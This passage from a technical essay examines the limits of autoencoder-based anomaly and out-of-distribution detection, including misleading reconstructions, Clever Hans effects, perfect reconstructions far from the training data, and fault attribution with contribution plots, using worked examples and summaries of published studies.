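The decoder returns the average of the two numbers, twice. With squared error as the score and a threshold of 4, the detector behaves like this:

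| Input | z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 0 | accept |
| (3, 1) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 2 | accept |
| (4, 0) | 2.83 | (2, 2) | 8 | flag |
| (10, 10) | 14.14 | (10, 10) | 0 | accept |

Someone who sees only the reconstruction (2, 2) cannot tell whether the detector accepted or flagged the input. The reconstruction depends only on the sum of the two input numbers, while the detector's score is the reconstruction error, (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which depends only on their difference. The reconstruction therefore shows only the part of the input that does not affect the score.

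A deep autoencoder divides its inputs less neatly, but any encoder that compresses still has to give some different inputs the same or nearly the same latent representation. Their reconstructions will then also match or nearly match. A person and a hedge could come out as the same blurred figure, and the detector would accept the person and flag the hedge.

Showing the input next to the reconstruction removes the ambiguity, since (4, 0) beside (2, 2) looks different from (2, 2) beside (2, 2). But any display that includes the input rules out an opposite decision, even if it adds nothing else, because the detector computes everything from the input. The value of the pair therefore depends on whether a person can work out the score from it, which requires knowing the measure of difference and the threshold. This is easy with squared error on two numbers but close to impossible by eye with LPIPS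 on a photograph.

Still, the decision in this case does depend on the reconstruction. If the reconstruction of (4, 0) were (4, 0) instead of (2, 2), the error would be zero and the input would not be flagged.

### When the score is a distance in latent space

If the detector keeps the same encoder but scores each input by the distance from z to a prototype at 2.83, the inputs (2, 2) and (4, 0) both score zero, and the detector accepts both. The decoder does not affect these scores. If it is replaced with one that outputs (√2·z, 0), the displayed reconstruction of both inputs changes from (2, 2) to (4, 0), but their scores stay at zero. In the railway case, an engineer could install a decoder that draws a train whatever z is, and a detector that used only latent distance would still flag exactly the same images.

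Developers train the decoder together with the encoder, and reconstruction is part of what shapes the latent space, so the decoder helps to explain how the encoder came to represent images as it does. After training, however, the decoder has no effect on the score of a new image. Orglmeister and colleagues got different pictures by training with different reconstruction losses, but they retrained the whole model each time. A clean test would freeze the encoder, train a second decoder on the same latent representations and compare the pictures.

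The reconstruction and the score are both computed from z, so the reconstruction can be informative about a decision it did not influence, provided that the differences in z that change the score are visible in the reconstruction. An engineer can check this by taking the z of a flagged input, moving it towards its nearest prototype until the score falls below the threshold, and decoding the points along the way. If the decoded images hardly change, the reconstruction cannot have shown why the detector flagged the input.

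ProtoDistVAE uses both kinds of score, so its reconstruction can be an ingredient of one flag and a bystander to the next.

### When the picture is a decoded prototype

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of decoding prototypes in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their network turned a handwritten digit into 40 numbers, measured its squared distance to each of 15 prototypes, and computed the class from a weighted sum of those distances. It classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, about the same as an ordinary network of similar size. They describe the resulting explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes".

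That description is accurate for the distances and the weights but too generous for the pictures, because the paper says the method can use "any type of decoder" to draw the prototypes. Two decoders could draw the same prototype differently without changing any classification. The paper objects to explanations produced after the fact because several conflicting ones can all look convincing, and pictures from different decoders could have the same problem.

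Li, Liu and colleagues include a term in their training objective that pulls each prototype close to at least one encoded training image. If the decoder is continuous, latent points that are close enough together decode to similar pictures, so the decoded prototype should look like something real. This makes a sensible picture more likely, but we still need to check separately whether the picture represents the right point.

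*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) describes a check that takes little compute. It decodes a latent point into a picture, encodes that picture, and measures how far the new point is from the original. A large distance means that the encoder and decoder are inconsistent in that region. If the encoder maps the picture of the "person" prototype φ to a point far from φ, then the picture does not show the prototype as the encoder represents it.

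Geirhos and colleagues ran a comparable check on feature visualisations by feeding them back into an image classifier. In the first two thirds of the classifier's layers, the activations for a "cat" visualisation differed from those for pictures of real cats about as much as the activations for pictures of other classes did. They caution that passing such a check does not show that a method is trustworthy.

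Even a perfect picture of the prototype would be the same for every input nearest to that prototype, so it can't explain why some of those inputs are flagged and others are not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* avoids this problem by computing its score from the same counterfactuals that it displays.

### Right flags for the wrong reasons

The reason for a flag may be a bad one, even when the flag is correct. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that people believed could do arithmetic but that was responding to unintended gestures by its trainer and other people.

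Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in three kinds of detector, including an autoencoder scored by squared reconstruction error. The detectors learned from normal examples, such as photographs of undamaged bottles, and had to pick out abnormal ones. The researchers divided each anomaly score among the pixels that produced it and compared the result with the pixels labelled abnormal in the datasets. Their "Clever Hans score" is the AUROC minus the match between the two, both as percentages. A high value means the detector does well while relying on the wrong pixels.

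For bottles, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 95.0% and a Clever Hans score of 69.1, which puts the match at only about 26%. In one photograph, taken from above, a large contamination sits in the middle of the bottle, but the anomaly score came from fine details near the outer edge. The decoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal patterns at the edge. An inspector looking at that reconstruction would presumably see the contamination still there and not know what had produced the anomaly score.

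Similarly, the autoencoder perfectly separated normal handwritten digits from digits whose white interiors had turned black (AUROC 100%), but only the contours contributed to its scores. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this more to the detector's structure than to its data. When an input is far from the training data, its reconstruction can be far from the real data too. The difference between input and reconstruction then consists largely of features that have little to do with the abnormality.

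The method correctly locates the error but can miss its cause, because it treats the reconstruction as fixed when it divides up the score. The reconstruction actually depends on the whole input. If the bottle's contamination had made the decoder render the edge badly, the method would still have assigned the error to the edge.

A model that decides for the wrong reason can fail when conditions change. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied D2Neighbors, a simple defect detector that scores a product photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar training photographs. It did well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. To see what it relied on, they broke down its scores by pixel and by frequency. Low frequencies are the broad shapes in an image, and high frequencies are fine variations from one pixel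 to the next. Most of the score came from the actual defects, but a noticeable part came from irrelevant background, mainly its high frequencies.

The researchers then changed how the software shrank the photographs before analysis. The new method smooths out jagged edges, so the images were, if anything, better. But smoothing also removes high frequencies, which lowered every image's score, so more defective products scored below the threshold. F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of defects caught, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 of PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector that compares patches using a neural network's features, dropped from 0.92 to 0.85.

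No test on the original images would have revealed the problem. Showing the most similar training photograph wouldn't have revealed it either, even though that photograph is used to compute the score, because an inspector would compare it with the flagged image, notice the defect and agree with the flag. The paper did not test autoencoders, but one that sums squared errors over pixels might well have the same weakness, since any fine detail the decoder leaves out adds to the error.

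### Which unusual inputs detectors miss

Another difficulty is that an explanation that accompanies flags never appears for the inputs a detector misses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks of medical and industrial images. For small, hard-to-detect artefacts, most methods did better when the artefact resembled the part of the image that the classifier was trained to assess, although one might expect the strangest-looking inputs to be the easiest to catch. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people who were counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

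In one benchmark, the classifier judged skin lesions, which are reddish, and the OOD images had ink marks on the skin. The Mahalanobis score, a widely used latent-distance method, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Red ink might have differed from black in other ways, such as where doctors put it. To control for such differences, the researchers digitally recoloured another artefact, the colour charts that appear in some photographs. Most methods again detected charts in lesion-like colours more easily.

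An experiment with chest X-rays gives the most direct evidence that the classifier's target matters. The classifier detected enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and the artefacts were small squares of varying brightness. AUROC for detecting the squares fell by an average of 6.31% from the brightest to the darkest. After the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new models, the dark squares were easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.28% from the darkest to the brightest.

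The size of the effect depended on the kind of detector. On the real skin images, methods that use the network's internal features lost 7.1 percentage points of AUROC on average when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's, while confidence-based methods lost 1.5. In one of the worst cases, a method that measures distance to the nearest training examples in latent space fell from 71.0% to 36.9%, which is below chance, on metal nuts with ink on them, though there were only 16 such images. Only one method showed no loss on any of the three skin benchmarks. It uses a diffusion model, a network that rebuilds images by removing noise, and scores each image by its squared reconstruction error. This is encouraging for reconstruction error as a score, but the result comes from a single method that is quite different from an autoencoder.

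The likely cause is again that the model retains information the decision hardly uses. Anthony and colleagues found that the latent directions that best separated artefacts by colour tended to be those along which the training data varied most (a rank correlation of 0.47). The Mahalanobis score and several related methods give these directions less weight because large deviations along them are common in the training data. Black ink can therefore change the latent representation substantially while barely changing the score. A decoder using the same representation could draw the ink clearly on an image that the detector had accepted.

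These misses matter because the classifier's accuracy was about 20 points lower on images with purple ink and 9 points lower on images with black ink. Training on randomly recoloured images did not reliably help, and a strong version of it lowered accuracy on normal images by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the latent representation narrowed the gap for several methods.

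### What developers gain

Defenders of such pictures could accept all of this and still argue that the pictures help developers spot faults, such as the stray male prototype that Gautam and colleagues found. This is a strong reply, since finding a fault can lead to a repair. After Kauffmann and colleagues discovered the reliance on high frequencies, they added a blurring step before D2Neighbors, which raised its F1 under the new resizing from 0.80 to 0.93. The same step raised PatchCore's F1 from 0.85 to 0.96.

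They found that fault by analysing the score, though, not by looking at what the model represented. Blurry reconstructions might have led an autoencoder's developer to suspect something similar, but the developer would have needed a measurement to show that the flags depended on it. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using feature visualisations to explore rather than to confirm.

For the railway detector, this would mean treating the human figure in the hedge as a hypothesis that vegetation is encoded near the person prototype. The developer can test this by encoding a few hundred pictures of hedges, measuring their distances to both prototypes and counting how often each of the two scores triggers the flag.

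## Does a poor reconstruction mean that the input is unfamiliar?

A detector that scores inputs by reconstruction error relies on its autoencoder reconstructing familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. Either condition can fail without the other. If the autoencoder reconstructs some familiar inputs badly, the detector raises false alarms, and a large error does not show that an input is unfamiliar. The detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs well, so a small error does not show that an input is familiar.

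A poor reconstruction often does mean that the input is unfamiliar. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on 60,000 handwritten digits and then added one picture of a shoe to a test set of 10,000 other digits. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062. The second largest, 0.022, came from a digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. Any threshold between these two errors would have separated the shoe from all the digits. But Michelucci warns that autoencoders with different architectures may pick out different outliers, and suggests averaging the errors of several models.

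### Perfect reconstructions far from the data

A shoe among digits is an easy case, but Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that even the simplest autoencoder can reconstruct inputs that are far from its training data. The earlier autoencoder, which replaces both numbers in a pair with their average, is an example. If its training data lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (5, 5), the input (3, 1) is close to the data but has a squared error of 2. The input (100, 100) is about 134 units from the nearest training point, but its error is zero because the autoencoder returns it unchanged.

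The same happens in any linear autoencoder, which can only multiply its inputs by weights and add up the results. After successful training it keeps the d directions along which the training data vary most. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix V. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV = I, the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. If the data are centred on zero, the reconstruction of an input x, written as a row of numbers, is

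x̂ = xVVᵀ

Now take any list c of d numbers and construct the input a = cVᵀ. Its reconstruction is

â = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero however large the numbers in c are. If c points outwards from the edge of the data, a can be as far as we like from every training example. Training determines which directions the autoencoder keeps, but doesn't limit how far along them an input may lie. Letting the layers add constants doesn't help, because it only shifts the set of perfectly rebuilt inputs to pass through the average of the data.

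Most modern networks are not linear. Many use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. But a ReLU network is linear, apart from added constants, as long as the same units stay active. Beyond the edge of the data, the set of active units may stop changing, so the output continues in a straight line. In the diagonal example, a ReLU autoencoder can learn the same weights as the linear one, plus a constant that keeps its unit active for all the training data, and it will still return (100, 100). Bouman and Heskes trained a small ReLU autoencoder on 100 points from a two-dimensional bell curve. Well outside the data, they found an area where the error was lower than in much of the area the data occupied.

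Sigmoid units level off when their input is very large or very negative, so a sigmoid network's output can't continue in a straight line indefinitely. In the same experiments, its low-error area ended near the data. When the data formed two clusters, however, the error was also low in a band between them, where the sigmoids that rebuild the clusters overlap. The error in this band was lower than for many of the training points.

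A theoretical result in favour of reconstruction error helps to explain this band. *ZigZag* (2022) points out that for some autoencoders the error is directly connected to the log-probability of the data. The underlying theorem, by Alain and Bengio, concerns denoising autoencoders, which learn to remove a small amount of added noise. If the noise has variance σ², then

x̂ − x ≈ σ² ∇ log p(x)

The right-hand side is the slope of the log-probability, whereas a detector needs the log-probability itself. The slope is zero both at a peak and at the lowest point between two peaks. Suppose the data follow two equal bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on −4 and 4. The formula gives an error of about zero at −4, 0 and 4, even though 0 is about 1,500 times less probable than either centre.

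### Searching for failures in images

To see whether this happens with images, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. Its latent representation had only two numbers, so they could search it like a map. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, passed the image back through the autoencoder and measured the error. One of these images shared some features with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the best-rebuilt training image had an error of 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, gave an error of 0.022 to a blend of the two digits, against 1.61 for its best-rebuilt training image. (These errors must be totals over all the pixels, since an average could not exceed 1, so they are not comparable with Michelucci's.)

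The gaps are enormous, but the search method made large gaps more likely. The decoder generated the images, so it could draw nearly everything in them, whereas every real digit has details that two numbers can't capture. The experiment shows that such inputs exist, but it doesn't show that a camera would often produce one. Failures also depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed that set the network's starting weights. Some low-error regions vanished after one round of training and reappeared after the next. One suspicious region contained only slanted 1s, which a detector should accept.

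Bouman and Heskes conclude that a developer with only familiar data cannot tell whether a particular network will fail on future inputs. They advise developers to search for clearly unfamiliar inputs that an autoencoder fails to flag before relying on it. If the latent space is too large to search with a grid, they recommend using an optimisation algorithm.

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 but used the other seven digits as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 0.866, so these real OOD digits usually had larger errors than the familiar ones. The digit 1 was an exception, because an autoencoder with nine latent dimensions reconstructed 1s with small errors although its training data contained none.

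Their explanation is geometric. Suppose inputs consist of three numbers, and the familiar ones are all multiples of either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0). A linear autoencoder that reconstructs (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) perfectly must also reconstruct their sum, (5, 5, 0), which belongs to neither group. It can still reconstruct (0, 0, 5) poorly, which would mark that input as unfamiliar. A nonlinear network could learn to reconstruct only the two groups, but ordinary training doesn't reward this.

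### Easy images and rare ones

Reconstruction error also depends on how much fine detail an image contains. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its squared error on the most strongly blurred photographs was about one ninth of its error on the sharp ones. Across seven blur settings the average AUROC was 0.133, so a blurred image usually had a smaller error than a sharp one. Bercea, Rueckert and Schnabel (2022), in *What do we learn?*, found the same effect with a VAE trained on chest X-rays. Its AUROC for detecting chest CT scans, which are smoother than X-rays, was 0.14. A misted camera lens might similarly lower a detector's score when an operator needs a warning.

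Inputs made up of small numbers are easy to rebuild too. As Zhou shows, for as long as the same units are active a ReLU autoencoder computes x̂ = Γx + B, with a fixed matrix Γ and a fixed list B, so that

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

This ceiling on the error falls as the input's length ‖x‖ decreases. The effect caused a serious problem for Zhou's own method, which reconstructs a classifier's internal features, because unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors. On one set of scene photographs, reconstructing features instead of images reduced the AUROC from 70.0% to 7.5%. Dividing each error by the length of the feature vector raised it to 98.1%.

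An autoencoder can also produce a large error on an input that is familiar but rare. Training minimises the average error, so a detail that few images share has little influence on what the autoencoder learns to keep. Suppose two numbers describe each image of a passenger. The first, u, varies among all passengers, with a variance of 4. The second, v, is 10 for the one passenger in a hundred who carries an umbrella and 0 for everyone else, so its variance is 0.99. If u and v are unrelated, a linear autoencoder with a single latent number will keep u and reconstruct v as its average, 0.1. Passengers with umbrellas then get a squared error of about 98, even though the training set included some, and everyone else gets 0.01. An input with u = 100 and v = 0 also gets 0.01, even though its u is absurdly far from the training values.

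If OOD inputs are rarer still, such cases will dominate the flags.

Bercea and colleagues found that the largest reconstruction errors in healthy chest X-rays came from implanted devices, printed text and doctors' annotations. These errors were often much larger than those from small signs of disease. *Unsupervised abnormality detection in neonatal MRI brain scans using deep learning* reports that normal variation in the fluid spaces around newborns' brains stood out as a difference between a healthy scan and its reconstruction.

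A larger latent representation would let the autoencoder keep the umbrella, but more OOD inputs would also go undetected. Bercea and colleagues call this trade-off the "curse of resolution". Their shallow autoencoders, which compressed X-rays only a little, copied signs of disease faithfully but could also reproduce portraits of celebrities. Deep autoencoders turned the celebrities into chest X-rays, as the theory requires, but blurred the ribs of healthy patients. Neither kind was much use for distinguishing X-rays of COVID-19 patients from those of healthy people. An autoencoder that copied its input had an AUROC of 0.559, and a VAE that blurred it had 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

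### Checking the latent representation as well

Zhou counts an input as in-distribution only if its latent representation lies in the familiar region and its reconstruction error is small. This rule handles the simplest of these failures. In the diagonal example, the training data have latent values z between 0 and about 7.1. The input (100, 100) has z = 141, so it fails the first condition despite its perfect reconstruction. The input (4, 0) has z = 2.8, which is inside the region, but it fails the second condition because its squared error is 8.

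The rule follows from elementary probability. By definition, every ID input has its latent representation in the ID region, so the probability that x is ID equals the probability that x is ID and z lies in the region. This splits into the probability that z lies in the region, times the probability that x is ID given that it does. Zhou estimates the second factor from the reconstruction error. For that to work, several things must be true:

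- The developers must know where the region is. They have only a sample of ID inputs, so a rare one may fall outside the region they draw.
- The decoder must turn every point in the region into something in-distribution. If the region includes the gap between 0s and 1s, the blend that Bouman and Heskes found will meet both conditions.
- The decoder must rebuild ID inputs accurately, or the umbrella will still cause a false alarm.
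- An OOD input inside the region must differ from its reconstruction by enough for the chosen measure to register it.

Zhou tries to meet the second requirement by shrinking the region until the ID data fill it. But a smaller region makes accurate reconstruction harder, so the method may no longer meet the third requirement. For this reason, he reconstructs features instead of images.

### How much the repairs help

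A more refined check on the latent representation estimates how dense the training data are in each part of the latent space. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes DAGMM, which fits a mixture of bell curves to the latent representation and the reconstruction error together. In principle, this can flag an input that falls between two clusters, where there are few training examples. Bouman and Heskes are sceptical, because an OOD input can also land among familiar inputs.

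Memory modules instead limit what the decoder can produce. The network stores a set of typical latent representations during training and builds every reconstruction from them. According to Bouman and Heskes, this also severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct inputs of any kind.

A normalised autoencoder changes the training. It converts the reconstruction error into a probability,

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Z

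where T is a constant and Z makes the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to 1. Lowering the error at (100, 100) now takes probability away from the training data. During training, the method looks for inputs that the network rebuilds well but that don't resemble the data, and raises their errors. This addresses the flaw in the linear proof most directly. Bouman and Heskes mention it as an example of the constraint that ordinary training lacks, though they did not test it.

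Yamaç and colleagues use a cheaper version of the idea, which they call Push and Pull. They distort a training image x slightly to get x̃ and train the network to turn x̃ back into x. An added penalty applies if the output stays too close to x̃:

loss = d(x̂, x) + max(0, α·d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃))

Here d measures difference and α sets how far the output must move. The guarantee holds only near the distortions used in training. Still, the method raised the average AUROC for detecting degraded photographs to 0.929, from 0.504 with a plain autoencoder. Training included some artificial blurs, which presumably helped with the blurred test images, but it included no rain or underwater scenes, and the method detected those well too.

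On CIFAR-10 the gains are more modest. Yamaç and colleagues treated each of the ten classes in turn as familiar and the other nine as OOD, and report these averages:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DAGMM (latent density) | 54.4% |
| VAE | 58.3% |
| Autoencoder with memory | 58.5% |
| Push and Pull | 71.3% |
| Push and Pull, repeated in latent space | 71.7% |

The density model did worse than an ordinary VAE, and the memory made almost no difference. Even the best result got more than a quarter of comparisons wrong. Yamaç and colleagues also used a validation set containing some OOD images to choose which version of each network to keep. A developer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect wouldn't have such a set.

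Perceptual measures such as LPIPS don't help when an autoencoder copies its input perfectly, because the difference between two identical images is zero under any sensible measure. They can still improve what an autoencoder learns. Bercea and colleagues trained a deep autoencoder with an added perceptual loss, which raised its AUROC for COVID-19 from 0.681 to 0.734. Their full method, MorphAEus, which also deforms the reconstruction to fit the patient's anatomy, reached 0.868.

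In industrial inspection, the strongest methods have largely stopped rebuilding pixels. *Cross-Modal Mapping and Dual-Branch Reconstruction for 2D-3D Multimodal Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that detectors that compare an image's features with a stored bank of normal features perform strongly, but are often slow and need a lot of memory. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) takes features from a large pretrained network, maps them to their nearest normal equivalents and uses the distance between the two as the anomaly score. This distance is also a reconstruction error, but it is computed on features, so the operator gets a heatmap and no rebuilt image.

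One reason to keep reconstructing pixels is that people can look at the result. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) names poor interpretability as the main drawback of feature distances, because they are not direct reconstruction errors. This argument is weakened by the fact that a good reconstruction is not reliable evidence of a normal product.

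### Rebuilding a healthy version of a scan

In medical imaging, a doctor could use the reconstruction itself by comparing it with the patient's scan. A model trained only on healthy people's scans should produce a "pseudo-healthy" version of the scan, in which normal tissue replaces the disease and everything else stays the same. *Emergency triage of brain computed tomography via anomaly detection* uses such a model to move urgent cases up a radiologist's list according to how much each scan differs from its closest normal version.

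Many recent systems use diffusion models, which add noise to the scan until it obscures the disease and then remove the noise step by step. With too little noise the disease survives, and with too much the patient's own anatomy disappears. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*, compared such models with older ones on brain MRI scans showing 171 abnormalities. The F1 score in this table combines finding the abnormality with not marking healthy tissue:

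| Method | Abnormalities detected | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 25 | 2.2% |
| VAE | 90 | 11.6% |
| Diffusion with ordinary (Gaussian) noise | 114 | 14.6% |
| AutoDDPM (diffusion on suspicious regions) | 159 | 41.5% |

AutoDDPM, which Bercea had developed earlier with other colleagues, was clearly the best. But a detection counted if the model marked as little as 10% of the box that experts had drawn around an abnormality, and an F1 of 41.5% implies that even AutoDDPM marked a good deal of healthy tissue.

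The same study measures the quality of the reconstructions separately from detection. The first index uses LPIPS to measure how accurately a model rebuilds unseen healthy scans. The second measures how closely the reconstructions of diseased scans, as a group, resemble healthy scans. The third measures how well a model preserves healthy areas while changing diseased ones. Because the plain autoencoder copied its input, it did well on the first index and badly on the other two.

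Sixteen radiologists then rated 180 images from 1 to 5 for realism, quality and health, without knowing which were real. Thirty were real scans without disease, and the rest were reconstructions from five models. Overall, the real scans scored only slightly higher for realism than the reconstructions, although the three board-certified radiologists told them apart better than the thirteen residents did. The first index agreed closely with the realism and quality ratings, and the second agreed somewhat less closely with the health ratings.

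These ratings show that the reconstructions are plausible, not that they are accurate for the patient. The radiologists saw each image without the scan it came from, so they couldn't judge whether a model had preserved that person's anatomy. For that reason, the test left out the third index, which concerns how well anatomy is preserved. In the earlier chest X-ray experiments, when disease hid almost an entire lung, several models produced lung structures that were not visible in the scan. Such an image might score highly for health even though the added structures would be based on other people's lungs.

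To check a pseudo-healthy image, researchers need to know what the patient looked like without the disease. *Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) simulates disease in brain PET scans of healthy people, so the original scans are available for comparison. PET shows how much of a tracer each part of the brain absorbs. The paper defines "healthiness" as the average uptake in the altered region divided by the average in the rest of the brain. If the simulation lowers uptake in the region by 30%, healthiness drops from about 1 to about 0.7, and a good reconstruction should bring it back to near 1. However, the average can be correct even if the details are wrong, and the measure doesn't work for real patients because nobody knows beforehand where the disease is. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*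 (2025), a review, recommends that future systems show uncertainty estimates alongside the pseudo-healthy image, which could warn a doctor about the parts that are mostly guesswork.

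## Does the difference between input and reconstruction show what is wrong?

A residual map subtracts the reconstruction from the input, so the viewer doesn't have to spot the differences by comparing the two. For a photograph, the result is an image in which bright pixels mark large differences, and for a set of sensors it is a bar chart with one bar per sensor. People usually assume that the brightest patch or the longest bar shows what is wrong. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) automates this reading. When the total reconstruction error exceeds the threshold, the software picks out the sensors with the largest individual errors and looks up which part of the cooling system they belong to.

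If the OOD score is the squared error, the entries of the map add up to the score:

S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² = Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

The map shows exactly where the reconstruction differs from the input, but the fault may be somewhere else, because each reconstructed value x̂_i depends on the whole input and not only on x_i. An autoencoder that replaces two numbers with their average turns (4, 0) into (2, 2), so both numbers have a squared error of 4. The map is the same whether the first sensor should read 0 but reads 4, or the second should read 4 but has failed and reads 0.

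The map can't even show where other scores came from. ProtoDistVAE uses LPIPS and latent distances, and neither is a sum of squared pixel differences. Bouman and Heskes also showed that an autoencoder can rebuild an anomaly well, in which case the anomaly doesn't appear on the map.

### How a fault spreads

Engineers who monitor factories have used such bar charts since the 1990s, under the name of contribution plots. Their usual model is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the same directions as the linear autoencoder described earlier and discards the rest. With those directions again as the columns of V, and x now written as a column of numbers,

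x − x̂ = Cx, where C = I − VVᵀ

The ordinary contribution of variable i is its squared error, c_i = (Cx)_i². Now let variable j deviate by an amount f while every other variable stays at its average of zero. The contributions become

c_i = C_ij² f²

So every variable i for which C_ij is not zero gets some of the error, although nothing is wrong with it. Engineers call this smearing. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, attribute it to compression. The encoder mixes all the variables into a few latent numbers and the decoder expands them, so a fault in one variable can affect the reconstruction of another. Smearing tends to be strongest between variables that normally move together.

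It can even put the wrong variable on top, as Alcala and Qin (2008) showed in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*. Consider three sensors and a PCA model that discards only the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). Sensor 3 reads 3 too high:

| Sensor | Input | Reconstruction | Ordinary contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.67 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.67 | 4/9 |
| 3 (faulty) | 3 | 2.67 | 1/9 |

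The model reproduces most of the faulty reading and changes the two intact ones to fit it. Each intact sensor therefore contributes four times as much to the reconstruction error as the faulty one. A larger fault doesn't make the faulty sensor easier to identify, because all the contributions grow in proportion to the square of the fault's size. If sensor 3 read 300 too high, the contributions would be about 4,444, 4,444 and 1,111.

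### Resetting one variable at a time

Alcala and Qin propose measuring how much of the total error would disappear if someone could reset one variable to whatever value suited the model best. The best correction to variable i is to subtract (Cx)_i / C_ii from it, and this reduces the total error by

RBC_i = (Cx)_i² / C_ii

They call this the reconstruction-based contribution. C_ii lies between 0 and 1 and is small for a variable that the model mostly copies, such as sensor 3 in the table, where it is 1/9. Dividing by C_ii corrects for the copying.

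Their theorem states that if the deviation lies in variable j alone, no other variable has a larger reconstruction-based contribution than j. The proof is short. For such a deviation,

RBC_j = C_jj f²

RBC_i = C_ij² f² / C_ii

The total error xᵀCx is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative for any x. The determinant of a two-by-two block of C, C_ii C_jj − C_ij², therefore can't be negative either. Hence C_jj ≥ C_ij² / C_ii, and multiplying both sides by f² gives RBC_j ≥ RBC_i. In words, resetting the faulty variable to its proper value removes the entire error, and no other correction can remove more.

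The theorem allows ties. In the table above, dividing 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 by the matching values of C_ii gives 1, 1 and 1. The only relation this model checks is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ = 0, and changing any one sensor's reading can restore it, by 3 for sensor 3 or by 1.5 for either of the others. The tie is correct because the model gives no way to tell which sensor failed.

Now reverse the model, so that (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) is the one direction it keeps, and let sensor 1 read 3 too high:

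| Sensor | Input | Reconstruction | Ordinary contribution | Reconstruction-based contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 3 | 1.33 | 2.78 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

Both measures put sensor 1 first, but there is still plenty of smearing. The two intact sensors account for 44% of the squared error, and the reconstruction-based contribution of sensor 2 is nearly two thirds of that of sensor 1. (These contributions add up to 8.7, although the total error is only 5, so an operator should not read them as shares.)

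Alcala and Qin then simulated six sensors that depend on three underlying quantities and some noise. They added 2,000 faults of random size, each to one randomly chosen sensor. Among the faults that the squared error detected, the faulty sensor had the largest ordinary contribution 78.3% of the time and the largest reconstruction-based contribution 90.9% of the time. The theorem guarantees 100% only when the rest of the input is exactly average, or when the fault is so large that normal variation no longer matters.

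For the same faults, the rate rose to 97.9% when they computed reconstruction-based contributions to the sum of the squared error and a distance in latent space. The latent distance presumably helps because it reflects the part of a fault that the model copies into its reconstruction. ProtoDistVAE also combines two scores of these general kinds, so attributing its combined score to parts of the input might be better than displaying the residual alone, though nobody seems to have tried this.

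### Several faults at once

The guarantee does not hold for two faults. If sensors 1 and 2 both read 3 too high, the model from the last table reconstructs the input (3, 3, 0) as (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). The ordinary contributions are 0.11, 0.11 and 1.78, and the reconstruction-based ones are 0.2, 0.2 and 2. Sensor 3 has by far the largest contribution on both measures, although it is intact. In normal operation all three sensors rise together, so the two faults look just like a normal rise during which sensor 3 got stuck. Resetting sensor 3 to 1.5 would remove the error completely.

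Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated pairs of equal faults and found that ordinary contributions ranked the faulty sensors first in at most 7% of cases. Reconstruction-based contributions did better, but a much simpler method that ignores the PCA model beat every kind of contribution. It picks the sensors furthest from their own normal averages, measured in standard deviations. Even with a single fault, reconstruction-based contributions beat this method only when the fault was small. They also generally located faults less well when the model kept two or four directions instead of three, the number of underlying quantities in the simulated data.

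Some researchers advise using PCA to detect a fault and then looking at each variable's own deviation to locate it, unless the retained directions have a known physical meaning. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2018) also found variable-by-variable diagnosis more reliable.

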